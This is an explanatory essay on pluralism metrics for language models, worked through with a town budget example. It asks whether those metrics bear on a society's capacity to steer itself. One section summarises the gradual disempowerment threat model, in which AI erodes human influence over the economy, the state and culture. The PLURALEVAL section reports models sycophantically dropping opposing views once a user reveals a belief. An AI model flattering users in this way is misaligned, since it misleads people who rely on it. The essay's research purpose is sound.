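# Pluralism metrics for language models and a society's capacity to steer itself

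## What is a society's steering capacity, and why ask about it when scoring language models?

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems represent or serve people whose values and opinions differ. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a single model answers questions from many people who disagree with one another. Pluralism metrics score how well a model's answers cover, match or adopt the views of different people. Other researchers, mostly since 2025, have asked whether people would keep a joint say over their economies, governments and cultures if AI took over much of the work that people now do in them. Both groups of researchers discuss values, diversity and democracy, but a good pluralism score may not mean that a model helps the public govern itself. Checking whether it does requires a clear idea of what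 self-government involves.

Suppose a town council has a budget surplus and asks residents whether to spend it on buses, a tax cut or parks. They answer as follows.

| | Buses | Tax cut | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Northern half | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Southern half | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The two halves have equal populations, so the town's figures are simple averages of theirs. Buses are the most popular option overall, and exactly half of the town wants them. In the south, the tax cut leads, and 70% of residents want something other than buses.

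### What averaging hides

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape how a language model behaves. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns from the pooled marks to give any answer a single score, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this as the standard procedure and stresses that raters can disagree because a text is ambiguous or because their values differ, as well as through error. A single score can't record which of these caused a disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that the method assumes a model should fit the average preference, and so treats variation between people as noise.

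*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a group of raters in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Training on their pooled ratings produces a model that gives everyone direct answers. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three.

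With three options, a reward model can even rank first the option that the fewest people want most. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, when raters differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's data, learning from their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. The council's survey recorded only first choices, so this example assumes that everyone who wants buses or a tax cut puts parks second, and that park supporters split evenly on their second choice. If residents compare the options in pairs, parks tie with buses at 50% and beat the tax cut with 70%, an average of 60%. Buses beat the tax cut with 60%, so they average 55%, and the tax cut averages 35%. A reward model trained equally on all three comparisons would rank parks first, although only one resident in five wanted them most.

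That need not be a bad outcome. A town might reasonably want a Borda count, because it favours options that few people put last. But the rule has drawbacks, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) carries over from voting theory: averaging can dilute a large group's strong preference, it can erase a rare but important one, and raters who understand the rule can rate strategically. A town knows when it adopts a voting rule, but this rule comes with the training method and can go unnoticed.

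Experiments support part of this complaint. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reports a test with preference data from two groups of users, mixed in varying proportions. When one group dominated the data, a single reward model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences, and language models trained against it served that group relatively poorly. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after this kind of training and found that nearly all of them gave answers further from those of human survey respondents afterward. The models are old (LLaMA, Llama 2, the first Gemma and GPT-3), and the researchers call for larger tests. It is also somewhat unclear whose preferences go into the average. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that a company can give its raters precise instructions,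 which makes them less like voters than like jurors applying somebody else's rules.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that a pluralistic model might do instead. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable views in one answer, so its answer about the surplus would mention buses, the tax cut and parks. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does, recommending buses in 50% of its replies, the tax cut in 30% and parks in 20%. Under steerable pluralism, or steerability, the model faithfully adopts whatever perspective a user requests, such as that of a southern resident who wants lower taxes.

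These are different goals, and one model may not be able to meet them all. They all describe answers, but a town also has to make decisions. Leibo and colleagues consider steerability useful for personal assistants but not for systems that face a whole community, and their account of society helps explain why. They define a society as a group of people with lasting disagreements whose courts, legislatures and other institutions settle conflicts between them. They reject the idea that its members must share some deep objective, or would share one if they cleared up their misunderstandings. People who lose a decision go along with it because they regard the system as legitimate or because they cannot get out of its reach. If they are right, much depends on whether the institutions stay accountable to the people under them, and not only on how well the disagreement is represented.

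### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions could stop doing so without any AI system seizing power. Gradual disempowerment is their term for the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems now serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. Two kinds of control keep the systems doing so. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Implicit control comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought. A government, for example, has reason to keep its citizens educated and reasonably content because it needs them to pay taxes and staff its offices and army, and relies on most of them to obey the law without force.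 They think implicit control may well matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen these systems run without it.

AI could weaken both. In the United States consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of that output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because they can sell their work. If machines do the work for less, wages fall, and people lose some of their power to strike or to shape the market through what they buy. The state could tax the profits of AI instead of citizens' earnings, and replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections may continue, but governments could ignore voters at less risk to themselves. In culture, ideas have needed people to carry them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out. Machines that produce and spread ideas among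 themselves would remove that check.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy social system corrects a failing one, the correction can shift the burden elsewhere. A state that pays citizens an income from AI revenue repairs their finances but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, firms and states that insist on human labour and oversight lose ground to competitors that do not. All of this can happen while every AI system does exactly what its operator asked, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

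This argument rests on mechanisms, and the evidence for it is mostly historical analogy. The main case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and answers less to its citizens because it needs less from them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, and a rich rentier state can pay its citizens well and still give them little say. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in what they call relative disempowerment, where people stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than before, while their share of influence shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost influence over the direction of their civilisation. Income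 and life expectancy are therefore poor guides to whether people still steer their society.

The strength of the argument depends on whether AI will substitute for people in nearly all work, and on how much of the public's influence came from being needed. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those other tasks too. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can keep a state accountable to its citizens even when much of its money comes from elsewhere. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to run the country, and there has not yet been a state that needs neither its people's taxes nor their work.

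A society's loss of steering capacity is collective. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, distinguishes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe from what can happen to a single user in a single situation, and treats the former as more permanent and structural. Individual losses could contribute to the collective one. If people working with AI outcompete people working without it, and their work reflects human values less well, then a growing part of the economy and the culture will also reflect those values less well.

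### Setting aims, reaching them and changing them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on "loss of control" seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. Humanity has no central authority or agreed list of objectives, so at that scale they describe control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future people live in. They give the ozone layer as an example of success, because people noticed that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban. Control on this account is always relative to somebody, so a council can be in control of a surplus when the residents are not.

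*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a draft position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), is about a society's capacity to articulate its own interests and realise them through accountable institutions. This capacity rests on a social pillar, the processes by which citizens form, contest and revise their beliefs and preferences, and a political pillar, the institutions that turn those preferences into binding decisions. AI can damage either pillar or the connection between them. For example, one person could use a chatbot to write thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation. No single comment does any harm, but the agency must either make it harder to comment or stop taking comments seriously. This can happen even when models are well-behaved and most people still have work, so the danger does not require the near-total automation that Kulveit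 and colleagues have in mind.

The two definitions overlap a good deal, but each specifies something the other leaves vague. Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions. If the council had signed a contract for buses before it ran the survey, half of the residents would have got what they wanted without having controlled anything. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come close to this point by requiring that citizens' input actually influence decisions, and they add accountability. Chin and colleagues think humanity's goals emerge from markets, fashion and billions of private choices. There is no office where people can object to goals formed this way, and it is hard to say how to measure whether people had set them. Institutions leave behind votes, budgets and appeals that researchers can examine, but a definition tied closely to institutions might miss a loss of steering capacity outside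 them.

Steering capacity is a working name for what both are after: how far people can jointly form aims, have outcomes follow those aims, and revise or reverse earlier decisions. It is a property of people and their institutions, and is different from the steerability of a model. To form joint aims, the town's residents need to hear one another's reasons as well as fill in a survey. North and south might then settle on something that neither had proposed, such as buses with most of the new routes in the south. Outcomes follow the residents' aims if the money would have gone elsewhere had they wanted something else. Residents can revise earlier decisions if, when the buses run empty, they can get both the decision and the procedure that produced it changed.

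A town can have some parts of this capacity without others, and some residents can have more of it than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses human agency as a value between 0 and 1, but that value doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A town where the northern half always gets its way could score the same as one where the two halves take turns. The paper also distinguishes limited influence at a given moment from permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The power to revise is therefore especially important, because residents who keep it can recover from a bad decision or a bad way of making decisions.

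### How a score could bear on steering capacity

Pluralism metrics describe what a model produces. Nobody designed them to measure self-government, but their advocates claim a connection. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and they offer benchmarks that model a jury of differing raters as a concrete approach to democratic alignment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, want researchers to move beyond scoring models and evaluate whole systems. Whether the two positions conflict depends on which of three purposes a score is meant to serve, and each purpose calls for different evidence.

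A metric could measure steering capacity or one of its parts. Its reading would then have to fall when people lose influence and recover when they regain it, even if nothing else changes. For the town, one such metric is how far the council's spending moves when residents change their minds. To test a metric of this kind, we can find or construct cases in which only influence differs and check whether the reading differs too.

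A metric could instead measure a cause of steering capacity. Perhaps residents who hear the case for all three options argue better and reach agreements they would otherwise have missed. A score for how many options a chatbot mentions would then be useful, even though it doesn't directly measure who decides. Testing this requires an experiment that gives some groups the more varied answers and others the usual ones, then compares what the groups manage to do together. A good score still wouldn't guarantee steering capacity, because other causes can fail. For example, the council might be as likely to ignore well-informed residents as uninformed ones.

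A metric could also give early warning. It would need to change before influence was lost and seldom change otherwise, but it would not need to measure influence or contribute to it. If the council's officials stopped reading residents' objections months before the council stopped acting on them, a count of unread objections would be a useful warning. The evidence for such a metric would be a record of past cases showing how early the warning came and how often it was false. No such record exists for losses on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so any claim that a metric gives early warning of them has to rely on smaller cases or on theory.

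Cultural change is even harder to detect early. *Memetic Capture* (2026) presents cultural disempowerment as self-concealing, because culture forms the preferences by which people judge it. If AI gradually reshaped what the residents valued, they would just find themselves wanting different things, and a council that followed their wishes would look as responsive as ever. The claim that people cannot recognise such a change is probably too strong, since they sometimes look back and resent how advertising or propaganda formed their tastes. But it is a fair objection to any warning method that relies on complaints or declining satisfaction. To detect this kind of loss, researchers would need to track how the residents came to want buses, as well as whether they got them.

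## What do scores for coverage and diversity of views measure?

A chatbot can offer people many views by putting them all into one answer, as Overton pluralism requires, or by giving different answers on different occasions. Researchers often call both diversity, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose residents ask each of three chatbots ten times what the council should do with its surplus.

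| What the chatbot does | Options in each answer | Options across ten answers | Different answers among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes all three options every time | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Recommends buses every time | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Recommends one option, which varies | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |

If we count different answers, the chatbot that always describes every option scores no better than the one that always recommends buses. If we pool the ten answers, the chatbot that varies its recommendation scores as well as the one that describes every option, although each resident who asks it hears about only one. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticises pooled measures because they show that every view appears somewhere in a model's output, while each person sees only their own conversation.

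### Coverage in a single answer

OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, scores single answers. It starts from the Overton window, the set of views on a question that count as reasonable, and defines an answer's coverage as a fraction:

coverage = reasonable views that the answer represents ÷ all reasonable views on the question

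A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so the maximum is 1.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States to find out which views exist and whether an answer represents them. The sample was chosen to reflect the country by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The study used 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values in areas such as work, religion and family. For each of three questions, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then put people who voted similarly into the same opinion group, without using their ratings. An answer covers a group if its members rate the answer at least 4 on average, where 4 means "mostly represented".

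This is stricter than the paper's definition, which requires only that most of a group feel represented. If 70% of a group rate an answer 4 and the rest rate it 2, the average is 3.4, so the group counts as missed.

In the town, we can treat the supporters of each option as one group. Suppose a chatbot's answer explains the case for buses and for a tax cut but mentions parks only in passing. The bus and tax-cut groups give the answer an average rating of at least 4, and the parks group does not, so its coverage is 2/3, or about 0.67. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted version, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. The answer's weighted score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. This score depends on whose opinions supply the weights. If supporters of each option rate the answer the same way in both halves of the town, its weighted score is 0.9 in the north and 0.7 in the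 south, while its unweighted score is 2/3 in both.

Weighting groups by size can hide the neglect of a small group, but without weighting, a few people can change the score substantially. One of the benchmark's questions, on gun control, produced six groups. An answer that satisfied the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a 5% group with a mixed position would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. About 60 people answered each question, so a 5% group is roughly three people, and one of them could determine whether the answer counts as covering that group.

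The eight models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and all eight have since been overtaken. They scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.17. Even if we count a group as covered when any of the eight models satisfied it, the score rises only to 0.69.

The weighted scores are harder to interpret. They averaged 0.48, but a model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to exceed that. The models seem unlikely to omit the most common opinion so often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups because people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it. If that's right, noisy ratings explain part of the gap between these scores and 1, and the models omit fewer views than the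 scores imply.

The ranking of the models also depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on the 15 political questions, where o4-mini did best. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with results from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Among the seven models compared, models with higher coverage on the 15 political questions tended to look more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). The researchers' explanation is that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. This is plausible, but a correlation of that size among seven models could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that neutrality and coverage are different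 than that developers must trade one for the other.

### Replacing the human raters

A study with 1,208 people is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings. It predicted each participant's rating of an answer from what that person had written and how they had rated other answers to the same question. They report that the resulting scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the scores from participants' actual ratings, where 1 would mean both put the models in the same order.

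This figure is less impressive than it looks. It covers only the 15 political questions, and it comes from replacing the human ratings of one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still rest on human ratings. If we use the published numbers to rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the rank correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh on the human ratings and first on the predictions. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge is also not much better at predicting individual ratings than a simple average of the participant's other ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings, against 0.64 for the average.

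Another reason for caution is that the language models tested in *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, tended to overcount the viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A judge with these faults might mistake "parks are nice, but the town needs buses" for an argument for parks.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLURALEVAL, a method that measures coverage without using raters. It draws views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. It breaks each comment into separate claims, groups the claims that express the same opinion, and summarises each group. A language model then checks which of these opinions appear in a chatbot's answers, and coverage is the share that do. This can capture differences that a list of options would miss.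 For example, two residents might both want buses, one because her father can no longer drive and the other because of the traffic, and an answer could include only one of these reasons.

The paper's main finding concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When a prompt revealed what the user believed, coverage fell because the answers left out opposing opinions. Revealing a belief also made the models worse at judging what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77.4% to 71.2%. A coverage score measured with neutral questions may therefore overstate the coverage people get in much of ordinary use. A resident who begins by complaining about her taxes might hear little about parks. If the chatbot does this with everyone, all three options will still appear across its conversations, but few residents will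 hear a case against the one they prefer.

PLURALEVAL also has weaknesses, several of which came up in peer review. One reviewer objected that it pools the opinions found in several sampled answers, when a user normally reads one. The model that matches answers to opinions agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs, and most of its errors were lenient, so the coverage figures are probably too high. Mundada and colleagues reply that the leniency affects all models alike, so comparisons still hold. This defence is reasonable for the sycophancy result, because the same matcher scored the answers before and after the user revealed a belief.

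The reviewers also wanted evidence that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters could judge this only if they already knew every view in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view, and this is a strong argument for keeping human raters in at least part of the process.

### Variety across answers and across models

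Other benchmarks measure how much answers differ from one another. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 prompts, drew ten answers to each, and counted how many were different. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other, so retelling a story with new names didn't qualify. To apply this test at scale, they labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on them.

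GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight people named eight different cars. Small models often varied more, but greater variety can mean lower quality. Llama 3.2-1B gave 6.7 different answers in ten, the most of any model, but it did worse than GPT-4o on a score that combined variety with quality.

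These models could produce more variety than they did by default. When Zhang and colleagues kept asking for a different answer within the same conversation, three leading models produced roughly as much variety as the eight people, who were all co-authors and probably vary less than the public does. It is also unclear how much variety users want. A chatbot that pretends to roll a die should give varied answers, but with advice about the surplus, variety could mean that the option a resident hears about depends on luck. The count also doesn't measure whether the options appear in proportion to anybody's opinions.

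In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for sameness both within and between models. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, converted every answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. If high scores do reflect similar answers, someone who asks a second chatbot gets much less of a second opinion than they might think.

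But a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues give only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison using many of the same answers. They took pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt in the same style. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

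Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, and they don't claim that models are varied. People have made that comparison since antiquity, though, and nobody has measured how often they would make it in reply to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

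They also found that telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the embeddings much more varied, but raised the effective number of ideas per topic only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was within the range of chance. Varied wording can therefore raise a diversity score without adding many new ideas. Even varied ideas need not be ones that people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that neither word-level diversity nor randomness can establish that a model covers views with human support.

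### Who decides which views count

A coverage score is valid if the answers that score well represent people's views rather than just mention them. A chatbot might write that some residents want more grass for their dogs, and an automated matcher could count this as the case for parks even if the parks group thought it was a caricature. OvertonBench has a better claim to validity because the people who hold a view judge whether an answer represents it. However, they might rate an answer highly because it is long or takes their side. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the influence of length and hedging to future work.

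The list of views also has to be right. Suppose the council's survey had separated playgrounds from woodland, and the chatbot's answer satisfied neither group. The same answer would cover two of four groups and score 0.5, although its weighted score would still be 0.8. If the survey had offered only buses and a tax cut, the answer would have scored 1.

To score coverage or diversity, someone has to decide which views are reasonable and when two views are different. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. These criteria can conflict when many people believe something that the evidence contradicts. In practice, OvertonBench counts the groups its algorithm finds among its American participants, and PLURALEVAL counts what Reddit users wrote, although its paper acknowledges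 that those users are not representative. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that benchmarks record who judged each view to be reasonable, since the score reflects those people's judgment. The same problem arises with factual questions: *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, which tests models on 1,139 contested claims from the open database Wikidata, notes that the legitimate answers can depend on whose authorities one accepts.

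The choice of which views to list has more influence once developers train models to score well. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering a list of views and keeping them distinct. A language model wrote the original lists, people reviewed them, and a language model later added views so that every situation had at least five. Training raised one small model's average score for matching the listed views from 17 to 47 out of 100, compared with 27 when the model was simply instructed to give several perspectives. Fu and colleagues report that their models also did well on OvertonBench, so the models probably learned something more general than the lists. Still, a model trained this way learns somebody's idea of which views are reasonable, and its score won't fall if it omits a view that nobody listed.

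A high OvertonScore is evidence that, on the benchmark's questions, most of the opinion groups in its sample rated the model's answer, on average, as mostly representing their view. A high PLURALEVAL score is evidence that a language model found most of the opinions from a set of Reddit threads in the model's answers. A high NoveltyBench score is evidence that someone who repeats a request will get many usefully different answers, whether or not those answers match views that people hold.

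## What do scores for matching a population's opinions measure?

A chatbot can describe buses, the tax cut and parks in every answer without showing that half of the town wants buses and only a fifth wants parks. Distributional pluralism concerns these proportions. Researchers measure it by comparing a model's answers with survey results from a reference population, the people whose opinions the model should match.

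Researchers start with a survey's multiple-choice questions and calculate the share of respondents who chose each option. Many surveys over-represent some groups, so researchers weight the respondents to resemble the whole population, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does for surveys of Asian public opinion. They then ask a model the same questions, calculate the share of its answers that goes to each option, and measure the distance between the two sets of shares. The model's score is the average distance across all the questions.

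Two datasets from 2023 established this method. OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions on 15 topics from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Its creators compared nine models with various demographic groups, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). GlobalOpinionQA extended the comparison to other countries with questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger successor that combines 20 datasets, whose participants come from more than 130 countries.

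### Calculating the distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If P(y) is the share of people who choose option y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that do, then:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population's. Suppose a chatbot recommends buses in 70% of its replies, the tax cut in 30% and parks in none. Its distance from the town is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

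Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

M(y) = ½ × (P(y) + Q(y))

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y) ÷ M(y))

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution predicts answers drawn from another. An option that nobody in P chooses adds nothing to KL(P‖M). Comparing the town directly with the chatbot would make KL infinite, because some residents want parks and the chatbot never recommends them. Comparing each with their average avoids this. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

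| Chatbot's recommendations (buses / tax cut / parks) | Total variation distance from the town | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the town |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% / 0% | 0.20 | 0.112 |
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| One third each | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.311 |

The chatbot that never recommends parks and the one that recommends the tax cut more often than buses are equally far from the town's opinions by total variation. The first is three times as far away as the second by Jensen-Shannon divergence. But the second gets the town's favourite option wrong, which might matter more to the council. Researchers can't tell from either number which mistake a model has made, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that they also report whether a model gives any support to less common answers.

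Many researchers use Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Wasserstein distance takes the order into account, whereas Jensen-Shannon treats options as unordered categories. Buses, tax cuts and parks have no natural order, so Wasserstein distance would add nothing here.

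A chatbot that recommends each option a third of the time knows nothing about the town, yet it comes closer than the one that never recommends parks. Hu and colleagues built their score around this comparison:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ distance of equal shares)

A perfect match scores 100 and equal shares score 0. On the surplus question alone, the chatbot that ignores parks would score −20. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Newer models have since overtaken all of them in general ability, but low scores against such a simple baseline show that a distance can look small even when the match is poor.

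### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a chatbot is told which half of town each user lives in but swaps the two halves' opinions. It gives northern users the southern distribution (30% buses, 40% tax cut, 30% parks) and southern users the northern one (70%, 20%, 10%). If equal numbers of people from each half use it, its recommendations average 50%, 30% and 20%, so its distance from the town is 0. But the recommendations each half receives are ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4 away from that half's own distribution. A chatbot that ignored where people lived and gave everyone the town's distribution would also be at distance 0 from the town, but only 0.2 from each half.

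This case is constructed, and nobody has shown that models swap groups so neatly, but they do match some groups much better than others. Hu and colleagues found that models did worst on religious and ideological groups. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average score against a global opinion survey (0.86), with GPT-4 and Llama 3 close behind. Every model's scores varied considerably between countries, and none matched all of them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an earlier analysis in which models came closest to the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and did worst on Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. A model could therefore have a good average score and still be a poor match for the people least represented in its training data.

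Scoring each group separately would show this, but smaller groups have fewer respondents. Hu and colleagues wanted to test combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, but decided against it because the survey results for such groups would have been too noisy.

### Probabilities, samples and stated percentages

Researchers can measure how a model's answers are distributed in several ways. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can label the options A, B and C and read the probabilities of those letters. They can also collect many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

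In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways of getting a model's estimate of how a group would answer, using groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. GPT-4's average total variation distance, where lower means a closer match, was 0.55 when they used its token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4 looked much worse than an uninformed guess by the first method and better by the other two.

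In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate flipping it. The token probabilities were far from the bias given in the prompt, while sequences of flips and stated percentages came much closer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using 32 million simulated survey answers. For the 2025 German election, stated percentages reduced the distance by about 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities. For the 2016 American election, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

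*Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that stated percentages match the shape of human opinion, while token probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. For example, a chatbot could correctly state that the town is split 50/30/20 and then recommend buses to everyone who asks for advice. Its distance from the town would be 0 by its stated percentages and 0.5 by its recommendations. Distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, depends on the second distance, though a pollster might want the first.

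Most general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* (2026) described human distributions more accurately than they reproduced them when sampled, while models built to simulate human behaviour tended to do the reverse. Scores based on stated percentages also seem to reflect general knowledge. Hu and colleagues used stated percentages for all instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow users' requests), and scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. A rising score could mean that models predict opinion polls better while the variety of advice they give stays the same.

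### What alignment training does to the match

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model learns to give a high probability to answers that people often write, so this stage could in principle reproduce how common each opinion is among the writers. Alignment training, such as RLHF, then favours the answers that raters prefer, and nothing in it preserves the original proportions.

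This could explain why Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that models matched people's opinions less closely after alignment training. Gemma's Jensen-Shannon distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and that of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so even before alignment training, both models were further from American respondents than Japanese respondents were.

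Some of the lost variety may reappear within single answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions from versions of Llama 2. The model without alignment training mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied. The aligned model gave both sides more often, and its answers were more alike. In the town, this would be like replacing a chatbot that recommends a different option each time with one that always describes all three. A multiple-choice test forces the model to pick one option, so it would detect the drop in variety across answers but miss the added variety within each answer.

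Results for newer models are more mixed. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improves the match on questions where people mostly agree and worsens it on questions that divide them. They attribute this to tuned models being better at following the instruction to simulate a group but concentrating their answers on fewer options. Among models with more than about ten billion parameters, the tuned versions did better overall. However, Hu and colleagues measured the untuned models by token probabilities and the tuned ones by stated percentages, so part of this advantage could come from the difference in method. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on health questions and found that versions without alignment training generally matched people's answers better.

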